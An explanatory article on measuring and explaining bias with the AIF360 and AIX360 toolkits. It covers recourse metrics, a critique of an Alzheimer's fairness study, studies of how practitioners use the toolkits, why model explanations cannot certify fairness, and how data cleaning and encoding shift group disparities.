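Checking a list of actions on everyone is more efficient than searching for each person's nearest counterfactual. It also needs only the model's predictions, so it would work for a scoring model that a bank rents.

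There are two main ways to combine the results for several actions. The *micro* view assumes that each person picks whatever works for them. The *macro* view applies one action to the whole group, as a government or employer might do with a training programme. Suppose a bank refused ten younger and ten older applicants, and nobody would benefit from more than one of two actions:

| | Under 25 | 25 and over |
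|---|---|---|
| Approved after cutting debt to 20% of the limit | 2 | 6 |
| Approved after waiting for recent inquiries to lapse | 4 | 3 |
| Approved through either action (micro) | 6 | 9 |
| Approved through the best single action (macro) | 4 | 6 |
| Actions that work for at least 30% of the group | 1 | 2 |

Older applicants have more recourse on all three summary measures in the last rows. The measure in the final row, which Kavouras and colleagues call *equal choice for recourse*, compares how many reasonably effective options each group has.

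None of these measures requires the user to specify how difficult an action is. Other measures in FACTS do include this difficulty, called cost, so their results depend on how the user defines it. Defining it can be hard because actions such as paying off $5,000 and waiting six months have no obvious common unit.

Even when the costs are agreed, the way they are summarized can change which group seems worse off. Kavouras and colleagues give an example with ten employees, five from each of two racial groups, whom a model rejected for promotion. The average cost of recourse is 2.0 for the first group and 2.2 for the second, so the second seems worse off, but one person with a cost of 6 raises its average. If nobody can manage a cost above 2, 60% of the first group and 80% of the second have recourse, so the first seems worse off. The model promotes both groups at the same rate, so statistical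 parity difference would reveal neither problem.

The user still needs that metric alongside FACTS, which considers only rejected people. A model could refuse most young applicants, and those rejected could still have as much recourse as rejected older applicants. The results also depend on which actions the user allows. No applicant can become younger, and advising someone to get divorced would be unethical even if it changed the model's prediction. As with the bias scan, some subgroups will rank high by chance, so the user should check the top results on held-back data.

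### The Alzheimer's study

No published study seems to apply both IBM toolkits to the same model. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) describes them one after the other in a list of tools but does not report using them together. The closest case is a September 2026 preprint that used AIF360 with LIME and SHAP, but not AIX360.

In *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) analysed data from 157 people with Alzheimer's disease and 600 with mild cognitive impairment, a less severe condition. They trained four types of model to tell the two conditions apart, treating men as the privileged group. They then tested five AIF360 mitigation methods and concluded that mitigation substantially reduced sex-related disparities without lowering performance.

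The main figure in their abstract does not support this conclusion. They report that disparate impact fell from 1.167 to 0.823, but a value of 1 means equality, so it went past equality and ended slightly further from it than it began. They also describe these figures as measuring predictions in the abstract but the dataset in the results section.

The starting disparate impact of 1.167 is also puzzling, because in the full sample 68 of 337 women and 89 of 420 men had Alzheimer's, which gives 0.95. The higher figure may come from only part of the data, but the paper does not explain it. A note to the results table also reverses the metric's direction by describing values below 1 as favouring women.

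The logistic regression model had little bias before mitigation, with a disparate impact of 0.997 and an equal odds difference of −0.036. Neufang and colleagues considered equal odds difference the most relevant fairness metric. The disparate impact remover brought it to −0.003, but that change of 0.033 is tiny compared with the 95% confidence interval for the original value, which ran from −0.19 to 0.13. The rise in balanced accuracy from 85.2% to 88.1% is more encouraging, but the test set included only about 227 people.

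Adversarial debiasing had an equal odds difference of −0.165, worse than this baseline. Neufang and colleagues trained the adversarial debiasing model with 100 random seeds and kept the version with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. If they chose it using the test data, which is unclear from the paper, its results are probably too favourable. In the abstract, this model has the highest balanced accuracy, 88.9%, but in the results table a random forest with the disparate impact remover has 89.3%.

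Neufang and colleagues applied LIME before and after mitigation, which AIF360's notebook does not do. But they did so only for the eight people, three women and five men, whose diagnosis the disparate impact remover had corrected. They ran statistical tests on each sex separately and found that the important features had become more alike. Three women are far too few to support a general claim about how the model treats women. The selection also leaves out anyone whose diagnosis mitigation made worse.

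The researchers expected mitigation to shift the model away from demographic proxies and towards features specific to the disease. Instead, LIME showed more gender-related features after mitigation, including caregiving and retirement. They interpreted this as a better balance between biological and social factors. That may be right, but they could also have presented the opposite result as a success. A bank that explains its model before and after mitigation should write down in advance which changes would count as an improvement.

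They used SHAP only on the adversarially debiased model. SHAP ranked cognitive test scores, daily functioning, age and brain volume as the strongest predictors, and sex was not among them. Without a SHAP analysis of a comparable model before debiasing, we can't tell whether debiasing reduced the role of sex.

### Getting the software to work together

Some of AIX360's methods need Python 3.6 and the rest need 3.10, so none officially supports 3.11, the version Neufang and colleagues used. According to PyPI, the packages AIX360 requires may also conflict with a user's other projects. Interpretable Model Differencing is available for macOS and Ubuntu but not Windows.

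The usual solution is to install the toolkits in separate environments and pass files between them. This is enough for ProtoDash, or for BRCG rules that approximate a model, because these methods need only a table of records and predictions. LIME, SHAP and CEM have to run the model on altered records, so they need more than these files. The easiest way to use LIME and SHAP is to install the original packages directly, as Neufang and colleagues did. AIX360 is then worth installing mainly for its rule learners, ProtoDash and CEM.

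The data formats also differ. AIF360 has an older interface with its own dataset type and a newer one that works like scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. AIF360 recommends the newer one and notes that the two may give slightly different results. The newer interface stores each person's protected attributes in the table's *index*, the labels that identify its rows. AIX360's medical tutorial begins by replacing the index with row numbers starting from zero. Doing this to an AIF360 table would remove the group information that the metrics use, although a copy might remain in the ordinary columns.

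Categorical features also need converting. AIF360's medical data use ten yes-or-no columns for marital status. If LIME changed these columns independently, it could create someone who is both married and widowed. AIF360 therefore includes an encoder that turns the columns back into one category for LIME, then restores the columns before the model makes its prediction. For BRCG, the user has to binarise the data instead.

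### What practitioners do with fairness toolkits

People may use the toolkits badly even when the software works. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners use AIF360 and Fairlearn for the first time. The participants described their thinking as they worked on a model to decide which Portuguese secondary-school students should get extra tutoring.

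Nine participants regarded sex as a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features, and none considered whether other features might carry the same information. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. AIF360's medical notebook also reduces a number to a yes-or-no outcome, so a person with ten visits counts the same as one with a hundred.

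Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason through the consequences of choosing a particular metric or sensitive feature. The short session may have encouraged copying, but participants said they would work the same way in their jobs. In response to a separate survey question, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

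Ten of the 11 wanted a toolkit that fit into their existing work, and eight mentioned Fairlearn's similarity to scikit-learn. *Comparison of the usage of Fairness Toolkits amongst practitioners* (Pandey, 2022) found the same preference among Fairlearn users. When asked why they chose it, one replied, "Have you ever tried to import data into AIF360?" These users had already chosen the rival toolkit, so they are not a neutral sample.

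In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners and compared how they worked with and without a toolkit. Toolkits made practitioners more aware of fairness metrics and more likely to use them. But toolkits did not lead practitioners to think about wider questions of harm, such as whether the model should exist at all, and could encourage them to treat fairness as a box to tick. Bellamy and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that AIF360's metrics do not capture the full scope of fairness in every situation. Balayn and colleagues also found that training, personal background and organisational incentives affected how people used the toolkits, so better software would solve only part of the problem.

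None of these studies observed anyone combining a fairness toolkit with AIX360. Since many users copy the examples they find, a complete notebook that uses both toolkits might help more than another algorithm. Someone who copied AIF360's medical notebook today would explain only two predictions, both after reweighing.

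## Whether explanations can reveal unfairness

A regulator who asks whether the bank's model discriminates against young people might expect an explanation of the model to settle the matter. The reasoning goes:

1. An explanation shows which features drive a decision.
2. A model that gives the protected attribute no weight does not discriminate by it.
3. An explanation can therefore show that a model is fair.

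Versions of this argument are common. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that explanation methods can uncover bias and so ensure fair decisions. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also mention fairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles that link explainability to fairness and found that many were vague about which kind of fairness they meant or how explanations would bring it about.

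The premise about the protected attribute is the weaker one, because it can fail even when the explanation is perfect.

### A model that ignores the protected attribute

Suppose a bank approves everyone who lives in one district and refuses everyone else. The district is home to 80% of the privileged group and 30% of the unprivileged group, so these are also the two groups' approval rates. The statistical parity difference is −0.5, and the disparate impact is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375.

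The protected attribute has no weight in this model. Switching each applicant's group while keeping the address the same would not change any decisions, so SHAP gives the attribute a value of exactly 0 for every applicant. A readable version of the model would have a single rule, "lives in the district". These explanations are all accurate, but someone who searched them only for the protected attribute would conclude that the model is fair.

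The district is a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. Amazon's same-day delivery areas worked similarly. Alikhademi and colleagues found that the coefficients of a logistic regression on the COMPAS data revealed that the model used race directly, since being under 25 and being African American raised the predicted risk most. But they warn that a reader could easily overlook proxies in the same list of coefficients. In the Alzheimer's study, sex was not among SHAP's top predictors, but this cannot show that the model treated men and women equally.

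The bank could reply that it discriminates by address, not by group. In that narrow sense the premise is true almost by definition, and knowing whether a model uses a protected attribute directly is useful, since the law may forbid it. But the conclusion that the model is fair is a much broader claim. Deck and colleagues point out that judging fairness by direct use alone assumes that differences between groups, such as where people live, come from personal choices rather than injustice. An explanation of the model provides no evidence for that assumption.

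### When using the attribute narrows a gap

Giving the protected attribute some weight can also make a model fairer. Suppose a bank has credit scores for 100 past borrowers in each group:

| | Privileged | Unprivileged |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, score of 70 or more | 45 | 30 |
| Repaid, score of 60 to 69 | 3 | 15 |
| Repaid, score below 60 | 2 | 5 |
| Defaulted, score of 70 or more | 10 | 5 |
| Defaulted, score of 60 to 69 | 15 | 5 |
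| Defaulted, score below 60 | 25 | 40 |

With a cutoff of 70 for everyone, the bank would approve 90% of the privileged people who repay but only 60% of the unprivileged ones, along with 20% of the privileged defaulters and 10% of the unprivileged ones. Lowering the cutoff to 60 for the unprivileged group only would raise that group's rates to 90% and 20%, matching the privileged group's. Accuracy for the unprivileged group would rise from 75% to 85%, also matching the privileged group's. A cutoff of 60 for everyone would not equalize the rates, because the bank would approve half of the privileged defaulters.

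An explanation of the model with two cutoffs would show that it uses the protected attribute. An unprivileged applicant with a score of 65 is approved, but would be refused if they belonged to the privileged group. Someone who thought fairness meant ignoring the attribute would reject this model and keep the one with unequal error rates.

The same score can mean different things in different groups, which Deck and colleagues call *differential subgroup validity*. Their example is a university admission test that some students can afford to retake and train for, so the link between scores and later success may vary between groups.

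*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score that affects who gets a liver transplant. The score relies on creatinine, which doctors measure to assess kidney function. Women typically have less creatinine than men, but MELD applies the same reference standard to both sexes. It therefore tends to underestimate women's kidney problems, which lowers their chances of a transplant. An explanation would correctly show that the score gives sex no weight, but the unfairness arises because the score ignores sex.

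Lenders may not be free to set separate cutoffs for men and women. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* that US law bars lenders from considering gender in loan decisions. A bank that isn't allowed to set separate cutoffs would have to look for a score that predicts repayment equally well for both groups.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

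An explanation of a readable model, such as the district rule, shows what drives a decision. Post-hoc explanations are less reliable because they may describe the model inaccurately. For fairness, it also matters whether they are equally accurate for every group.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this by measuring *fidelity*, here how often the simple model behind an explanation gives the same prediction as the black box. They used LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate: a small decision tree and an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table shows how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average, in percentage points, when the black box was a neural network.

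| Data and groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, by sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps were large on two datasets for LIME and on one for the surrogates. When the black box was a logistic regression, LIME's shortfall never exceeded 2.0 points, possibly because LIME also fits linear models. Average fidelity was above 85% for all the models, so a user who checked only the average would have missed the gaps. The smallest group did not always have the least accurate explanations.

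SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its values then add up exactly to the prediction. This follows from arithmetic and does not show that SHAP attributes the prediction to the right features. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how such errors affect someone who judges a model's fairness from its surrogate. Call a surrogate's prediction minus the model's prediction its error. Then:

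gap in the surrogate − gap in the model = average error for the unprivileged group − average error for the privileged group

This follows from writing each surrogate prediction as the model's prediction plus an error, then averaging within each group. The classifier from the earlier sections approved 42 of 60 privileged people and 10 of 40 unprivileged people, a gap of −0.45. If a surrogate refuses six of the privileged people the classifier approved and approves eight of the unprivileged people it refused, the surrogate's approvals are 36 and 18. It agrees with the classifier on 86 of the 100 people, but its gap is only −0.15. Its average error is −0.1 for privileged people and +0.2 for unprivileged people, and the difference of 0.3 is the amount by which the gap shrinks.

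Equal fidelity would not prevent this. If the surrogate wrongly refused six privileged people and wrongly approved four unprivileged ones, it would be right for 90% of each group and still understate the gap by 0.2. Errors in opposite directions within a group, however, can cancel out. In Balagopalan and colleagues' tests, the groups' average errors differed by at most 4.9 points, much less than the largest differences in fidelity. The explanations therefore showed the gap between groups roughly correctly, but people in the group with the lowest fidelity were more likely to get an explanation that did not match the model's decision about them.

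Making the black box fairer did not reliably reduce the gaps in fidelity between groups. On the bar exam data, AIF360's adversarial debiasing reduced the network's gap in predictions from 14 to 9 points. The average difference between groups in the decision tree's fidelity fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but a second measure, based on how the tree ranks people, did not improve (5.8 before and 7.0 after). Retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups in the decision tree's training data mostly did not help.

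A simulation of law school admissions suggested that these gaps could lead to worse decisions for one sex, with more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applications. The simulation is only an illustration, because Balagopalan and colleagues took their figures for how people respond to explanations from a different task.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) goes further and argues that post-hoc methods with only black-box access cannot reliably certify that a model is fair. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading, which gives a regulator another reason not to accept a bank's own explanations as proof of fairness.

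### How explanations change people's judgements

Imperfect explanations could still be useful if they helped people recognise unfair decisions. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested this with 160 online workers and the COMPAS data. Four of the five researchers worked at IBM, including Bellamy, who also worked on AIF360. The team trained one logistic regression on the raw data and another on pre-processed data. Pre-processing changed the coefficient for being African American from 0.177 to −0.036.

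Each participant judged six predictions on a scale from 1 (unfair) to 7 (fair), with one of four styles of explanation:

- *Influence*: how strongly each feature counts in the model.
- *Demographic*: what share of the people with each feature value had the predicted outcome.
- *Sensitivity*: which changes to the person would change the prediction.
- *Case-based*: how many identical people in the training data had the predicted outcome, or the most similar person if there were none.

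Two of the six predictions would have changed if the defendant's race had been different. Dodge and colleagues call this "disparate impact", but AIF360 uses that term for a ratio it calculates. The data contained only 23 such cases, all close to the model's decision boundary, and the researchers deliberately showed them more often than they occurred.

Participants rated the pre-processed model as fairer and the race-dependent predictions as less fair. The two local styles, sensitivity and case-based, made the difference between cases clearer than the two global styles did. Sensitivity explanations were the most effective because they showed explicitly that a different race would have changed the prediction.

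But sensitivity explanations had this effect only on people who already thought it unfair to use race. The third of participants who considered it fair or were neutral did not rate the raw-data model lower. This finding needs confirmation because it emerged only when the researchers added participants' prior views to the analysis. Their first test of whether sensitivity explanations best exposed bias in the raw data was far from significant (p = 0.66).

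The four explanation styles came from *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), which used invented examples. In that study, the style mostly made no difference to participants who saw only one. Those who saw several styles for the same decision judged the case-based ones less just, and Dodge and colleagues found weak evidence of the same effect.

Later experiments also measured what people do with a biased model's advice. Goyal and colleagues asked 350 online participants to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. A model approved two out of five women and three out of five men. For some participants the model used gender, and for others it used the applicant's university, with attendance at a women's college as a proxy for gender. The researchers had added both features to real loan records and built in the bias.

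Explanations made participants more likely to notice that the model was unfair when it used gender, but had no significant effect when it used the university. In both cases, participants with explanations approved fewer women, so their decisions became less equal. Even those who recognised the bias tended to follow it, perhaps because the explanation gave them a reason to accept the prediction. Participants' accuracy rose, partly because the researchers had made women in the data more likely to repay late.

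Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, better separated the explanation from the model's behaviour. Participants decided whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers, with advice from one of two models. Both models gave the same recommendations, but LIME highlighted gendered words for one and job-related words for the other. A third group saw no explanations.

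Participants considered the model with gendered words less fair, although both models made the same recommendations. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule it than the other model, according to Gallaga in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article. But they were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They overruled advice that fitted gender stereotypes whether or not it was correct, for example by classing more women as professors. This happened to narrow the gap in error rates between men and women. When LIME highlighted words about the job, participants followed the stereotyped advice more often and the gap widened.

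These results suggest that people judge fairness by whether a model visibly uses a protected attribute, which is also the standard in the argument's second premise. The participants were mostly members of the public working on short tasks, so experienced loan officers might do better. Deck and colleagues also cite evidence that people's ratings depend mainly on whether the outcome is favourable, and that they tend to call a negative decision unfair whatever the explanation. A bank should therefore not count it as a success that explanations make applicants feel more fairly treated, unless the model did treat them fairly.

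### Finding the features behind a gap

Explanations are more useful once a metric has found a gap. In the district example, statistical parity difference shows that approval rates differ by 50 points, but not why. SHAP shows that the district determines every decision, and a count shows that 80% of one group and 30% of the other live in the favoured district. These two facts account for the whole gap, and the bank can then ask whether it has a good reason to favour that district.

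Among 467 papers on fairness in clinical AI, Liu and colleagues found 41 that used explanations to help assess fairness. Of these, 32 used them to explore how bias arises. Some checked whether an attribute such as race contributed strongly to the predictions, some looked for other features that drove the bias, and some compared which features mattered most in each group. Others among the 41 used explanations to show what bias mitigation had changed, or adjusted a model until its explanations agreed more closely with experts' explanations.

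The review counts how often researchers used explanations but doesn't measure how often they found the right cause. Liu and colleagues report that the causes of bias mostly remained unclear across the field, largely because researchers did not analyse the medical context enough. Context matters for MELD, for example, because an explanation would list creatinine among the important features, but only someone who knew that women typically have less of it would recognise the problem. Clinicians took an active part in only 33 of the 467 studies.

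Identifying a feature that a model relies on also does not show what to do about it. Deck and colleagues describe methods that use LIME to check whether a model relies on protected attributes and then drop them. If a bank dropped the protected attribute from the model with two cutoffs, the gap in error rates would return. Dropping a proxy can also fail. If the bank removed the district from its data but kept the applicant's nearest branch, a new model might learn almost the same rule.

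Goyal and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence for giving people a metric and an explanation together. Halfway through, they told participants that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. When the model used the university, participants who got both facts without explanations became more aware of the unfairness, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal. Those who got both facts and explanations became more aware of the unfairness and also approved more women. A bank that gives its loan officers SHAP values could also tell them the size of the gap and which of the listed features are most closely linked to the protected attribute.

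## Bias introduced by cleaning and encoding the data

Most methods in both toolkits start from a table with a number in every cell. Someone must first produce that table by deleting or completing faulty records, turning words into numbers and choosing which columns to keep. This *data preparation* can widen or narrow a gap between groups before AIF360 measures it, and Alikhademi and colleagues found no feature in AIX360 that would reveal the problem.

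Many writers call cleaning and encoding data "pre-processing", which is also AIF360's word for reweighing and similar mitigation algorithms. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) groups the two together, counting any step before training that influences fairness. Two separate tools are named FairPrep. The one by Oldfield and colleagues compares bias mitigation algorithms, while the one presented in *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) is for studying how preparation steps, such as filling in missing values, affect fairness. AIF360 has little more than a loading routine for ordinary preparation.

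### What happens when AIF360 loads a dataset

The loading routine is a class named `StandardDataset`. According to AIF360's documentation, it takes these steps:

1. Run the user's own preparation function, if there is one.
2. Remove the columns that the user does not want.
3. Delete every row that still has a missing value.
4. Replace each categorical feature with one column per category, containing 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. This is *one-hot encoding*.
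5. Mark each person as privileged or unprivileged.
6. Mark each label as favourable or unfavourable.

The routine removes columns before it deletes rows with missing values, so the choice of features affects who stays in the data. On the Adult census income data, AIF360's loader deletes 3,620 of the 48,842 records, leaving 45,222. Only type of employer, occupation and native country have missing values, so a user who keeps just age, years of education and sex loses no records.

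The loader prints a warning with the number of deleted rows, but not which groups they came from. AIF360's code counts only the rows deleted in step 3. Snyk's *How to use the aif360.datasets.StandardDataset function in aif360* reproduces the medical expenditure loader, which removes people with certain negative codes in its own preparation function. The survey uses such codes for answers like "refused" and "don't know". This removal happens in step 1, so the warning does not count these people.

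Step 5 reduces each text attribute to two values. Anyone whose value is not on the user's list of privileged values counts as unprivileged, including someone whose entry is "unknown". For the Adult dataset, the loader reduces race to white and non-white. Suppose a bank approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of non-white applicants, which gives a disparate impact of 0.67. If the non-white applicants are two equally large groups with approval rates of 60% and 20%, their separate ratios are 1 and 0.33, so the combined ratio is not accurate for either group.

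A user who doesn't want to delete incomplete rows can fill in the missing values in step 1. But Schelter and colleagues point out that AIF360 prepares the data before splitting it into training and test sets. If the user fills in missing incomes with the average income across all records, information from the test set leaks into training. It is safer to split the records first and calculate the average from the training set alone.

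### Who disappears with the incomplete rows

Schelter and colleagues looked at 32,561 of the Adult records, of which 2,399 were incomplete. Native country was missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. Their figures imply that deleting the incomplete records removes about 11% of non-white people's records and about 7% of white people's. Only 14% of the incomplete records were labelled as high earners, compared with 24% of the complete ones.

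Deleting people from a dataset changes disparate impact only if their favourable rate differs from that of the rest of their group, so losing more people from one group is not enough by itself. Suppose a bank has decided 100 applications from each group. Staff at one branch, which serves mainly unprivileged applicants, stop filling in the form as soon as they decide to refuse someone.

| | Privileged | Unprivileged |
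|---|---|---|
| All applications | 60 of 100 approved | 40 of 100 approved |
| Incomplete applications | 6 of 10 approved | 5 of 30 approved |
| Left after deletion | 54 of 90 approved | 35 of 70 approved |

Deleting the incomplete forms raises the unprivileged approval rate from 40% to 50% and leaves the privileged rate at 60%. Disparate impact rises from 0.67 to 0.83, which would meet the 0.8 target in AIF360's medical tutorial, although the bank has not changed any decisions. If 20 of the 30 incomplete unprivileged applications had been approved, deletion would have lowered disparate impact to 0.48. If 12 of the 30 had been approved, the same 40% as in the whole group, it would have stayed at 0.67.

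In the Adult data, most incomplete records belong to low earners, among both white people (85%) and non-white people (89%). Deleting these records therefore raises the share of high earners in both groups, which may be why it has little effect on the ratio between the two shares.

Deleting incomplete rows is still common. Holistic AI's fairness library also deletes them from Adult (*Source code for holisticai.datasets._load_dataset*), and so does *Where to Intervene?*, a 2026 benchmark. A bank that tests its model only on complete records does not learn how the model treats applicants who leave a field blank, yet it has to make decisions about them too.

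### Filling in the blanks

The alternative to deletion is *imputation*, which replaces each missing value with an estimate. In 530 runs on the Adult dataset, Schelter and colleagues compared deletion with two kinds of imputation, using logistic regression, decision trees and two AIF360 mitigation methods. One kind filled in the most common value, and the other used a neural network to predict the value from the person's other features.

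Neither kind was significantly more accurate than the other, and including the imputed records did not significantly change the models' disparate impact. The models were more accurate for incomplete records than for complete ones, but this is not a sign of good imputation, because more of the people with incomplete records were low earners. A model that labeled everyone "low income" would be right for 86% of them, compared with 76% of the people with complete records.

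Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. They collected 37 programs, mostly from the data science site Kaggle, that prepare one of five datasets and train a classifier. They removed one preparation step at a time, retrained the classifier, and compared the predictions for the same test records over ten runs. For approval rates, their measure of a step's effect amounts to:

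effect = statistical parity difference with the step − statistical parity difference without it

A positive effect means the step favours the unprivileged group. In the *Titanic* passenger data, 20% of rows have a missing value. Deleting these rows introduced bias in two programs, and programs that imputed the values were fairer. However, the programs also differed in other ways in how they prepared the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imputation. The estimates were also unstable because the data covers only 891 passengers.

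Whether imputation works depends partly on why values are missing. If a computer fault erases incomes at random, the remaining incomes are representative of the lost ones. If younger applicants leave the field blank more often, the bank can use age to improve its estimates. But if people leave it blank because their income is low, estimates based on the recorded incomes will be too high. *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) tested these situations and mixtures of them in 29,736 experimental pipelines. No imputation method was best for every type of missing data, and the trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and stability depended on that type, the imputation method and the model.

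Whether a value is missing can also be useful information, which ordinary imputation hides. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* found that adding a column marking missing values consistently gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than imputation alone. In the Adult data, though, a column marking a missing native country would also carry some information about race, so a bank should check whether its model uses such a column as a proxy for race.

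### Turning categories into numbers

*Label encoding*, an alternative to one-hot encoding, gives each category a whole number, such as 0 for clerk, 1 for driver and 2 for lawyer. Logistic regression would then treat a driver as halfway between a clerk and a lawyer. Biswas and Rajan found that label encoding introduced bias on German Credit and the *Titanic* data, whereas one-hot encoding did not. One *Titanic* program turned 667 surnames into numbers this way. Biswas and Rajan used one-hot encoding as the reference for measuring the other encoders, so their main results can't show whether it has an effect of its own.

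*Target encoding* replaces each category with the average label of the people in it. If a bank applied this to the protected attribute of the 100 past borrowers in the earlier sections, it would replace "privileged" with 0.67 and "unprivileged" with 0.25, the two groups' repayment rates. Every application would then include the past gap between the groups in its data. Small categories are a particular problem. If a town has two past borrowers and both defaulted, everyone from that town gets a 0. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes adding random noise to the encoded values so that the model relies on them less.

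*Beyond Binary Classification* (November 2026) compared label, one-hot and target encoding in a model that predicts diabetes and prediabetes from US health survey data. Predictive performance barely changed. The model was XGBoost, which uses boosted trees. These can separate numbered categories by splitting them repeatedly, so the result may not hold for logistic regression. The comparison also didn't measure gaps between groups.

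Dividing numeric values into groups involves similar choices. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) examined nine articles that use the Bank Marketing data, which records whether customers of a Portuguese bank took out a long-term deposit. Most treated age as the protected attribute but prepared it differently. The data also exist in several versions. The one described in Lale, a machine-learning library, has 45,211 rows and 16 columns, while Biswas and Rajan used one with 41,188 records and 20 features. Two papers can therefore report different gaps for "the Bank data" without either making a mistake.

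*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that encoding also affects explanations, using different age ranges and six ways of encoding race. One-hot encoding can also produce redundant explanations. In the paper's example, a feature for whether someone smokes becomes one column for smokers and another for non-smokers. If a model uses both columns, each can look less important than smoking is, as with the two overlapping inquiry columns in the credit data. AIF360's loader creates such pairs whenever a user declares a two-valued feature to be categorical. Before comparing features, the user should add up the SHAP values of all the columns that came from the same original feature.

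The label can cause a different problem if the user calculates it from the features. *Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) examines autism screening data in which toddlers have a positive label exactly when their questionnaire score is above 3. A model given the answers can reproduce this rule almost perfectly. Its error rates would be close to zero for both boys and girls, so AIF360 would report almost no difference between them, even if the questionnaire missed autism more often in girls than in boys. Ben Ammar and Karamti note that general toolkits such as AIF360 are not designed to detect this problem.

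### Scaling, selecting and filtering

*Scaling* puts features such as income and age on a similar range. Schelter and colleagues found that AIF360 left numbers on their original scale. On a dataset of 118 firefighters, logistic regression without scaling often failed completely, with accuracy below 50%, while decision trees gave the same results with or without it. A bank might therefore blame a mitigation method for a failure caused by unscaled data.

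Biswas and Rajan measured how four kinds of scaling affected statistical parity difference on German Credit, after an earlier step had removed some records to balance the labels:

| Scaling method | Effect with k-nearest neighbours | Effect with XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (mean 0, variance 1) | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Minimum to maximum | 0.095 | −0.006 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.079 | −0.036 |
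| Robust (median and quartiles) | 0.052 | 0.051 |

K-nearest neighbours predicts from the most similar records, so scaling can greatly affect its predictions by changing which records count as similar. XGBoost splits each feature at a threshold, so scaling should have almost no effect on it because the order of the values stays the same. The 0.051 in the last row therefore suggests that much of these differences may be noise.

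Feature selection often has larger effects. In one German Credit program, adding feature selection and a step that combines features changed statistical parity difference from −0.117 to 0.005. Biswas and Rajan attribute the change to feature selection. They also found that methods that keep a fixed number or percentage of the best features caused more bias than SelectFpr, which removes only features that fail a statistical test. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Adult, where keeping a percentage of the features shifted equal opportunity difference by as much as 0.44, compared with at most 0.10 for SelectFpr.

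Filtering out records that seem less useful can also increase unfairness. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) tested *data valuation*, which scores each record by how much it contributes to a model. Keeping either the 80% of records with the highest scores or the 80% with the lowest generally worsened fairness between the sexes.

ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS left out defendants with more than 30 days between arrest and screening, which removed more men than women. Biswas and Rajan, who treated race as the protected attribute in this dataset, measured an effect below 0.005 and concluded that the filter did not cause unfairness. Their result doesn't show how the filter affected the gap between men and women.

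### Checking each step

AIF360 has much of what a user needs to check data preparation. Bellamy and colleagues designed it to calculate metrics on both the original and the transformed data. When an algorithm changes a dataset, AIF360 creates a new copy that links to the previous one and records details of the algorithm. However, the loader deletes incomplete rows before it creates the first dataset, so this history does not include them.

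A user can get around this by loading the data twice, first with only the group, the label and a few columns that have no missing values, so that no rows are deleted, and then with all the features. Any difference in disparate impact between the two versions comes from the deleted rows. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that 67% of 204 software projects already used fairness libraries to check or improve their data, so for many users this check would be a small addition.

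AIF360 can also measure how unequally the deletion affects groups if the user makes "kept" the favourable label. In the bank example, 70% of unprivileged applications and 90% of privileged ones are kept, which gives a disparate impact of 0.78. For race in the Adult data, the ratio is about 0.96.

AIX360 could then help describe whose records were deleted. BRCG, trained on the labels "kept" and "deleted", might return a rule such as "under 25 AND applied at the northern branch". ProtoDash could pick typical records from the deleted rows and from the kept ones for someone who knows the bank's customers to compare. Both methods would have to use only the columns that are complete for everyone.

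Other tools deal with preparation more directly:

- Schelter and colleagues built FairPrep on top of AIF360. It splits the data first, learns imputation and scaling from the training part alone, and can report results separately for incomplete records.
- FairGround, the Python package by Simson and colleagues, makes the choices about missing values, encoding and columns explicit, so a researcher can change one and repeat the experiment.
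- mlinspect, which Schelter later helped to develop, follows the operations in a program's code and checks whether any of them changes a group's share of the data too much.
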